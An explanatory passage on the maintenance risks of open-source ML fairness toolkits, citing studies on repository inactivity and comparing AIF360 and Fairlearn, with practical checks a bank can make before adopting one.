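A bank that uses a mitigation method will probably have to retrain its model for years, so it needs software that keeps working as Python and scikit-learn change. But *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) found that only 20 of 62 open-source fairness repositories were actively maintained. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) reports the same share, 32%, as of 2024, and counts a project as active if someone had changed its code within the past year.

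A related study of 61 projects, *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025), found that 53% became inactive within their first three years. Projects from industry and other non-academic organizations were the most stable. These studies searched only GitHub and kept the top ten results for each search term, so the percentages may not apply to all fairness software.

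A toolkit's popularity is a poor sign of whether it is maintained. In the study of 61 projects, AIF360 had 838 forks (copies that other developers make to modify or build on the code) and Fairlearn had 418. Yet Fairlearn has published a release in 2026, and AIF360 has not published one since 2024. Recent code changes are also weak evidence of maintenance, because correcting a typo counts as activity.

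Before adopting a toolkit, the bank should check the date of the latest release, the Python versions it supports, and how quickly its developers fix reported bugs. It should also record the exact version of every package it uses and keep a small test with known results to run before each upgrade. If the bank needs AIF360 only for its reduction, it can remove one dependency by using Fairlearn directly, because AIF360's version calls Fairlearn's code.
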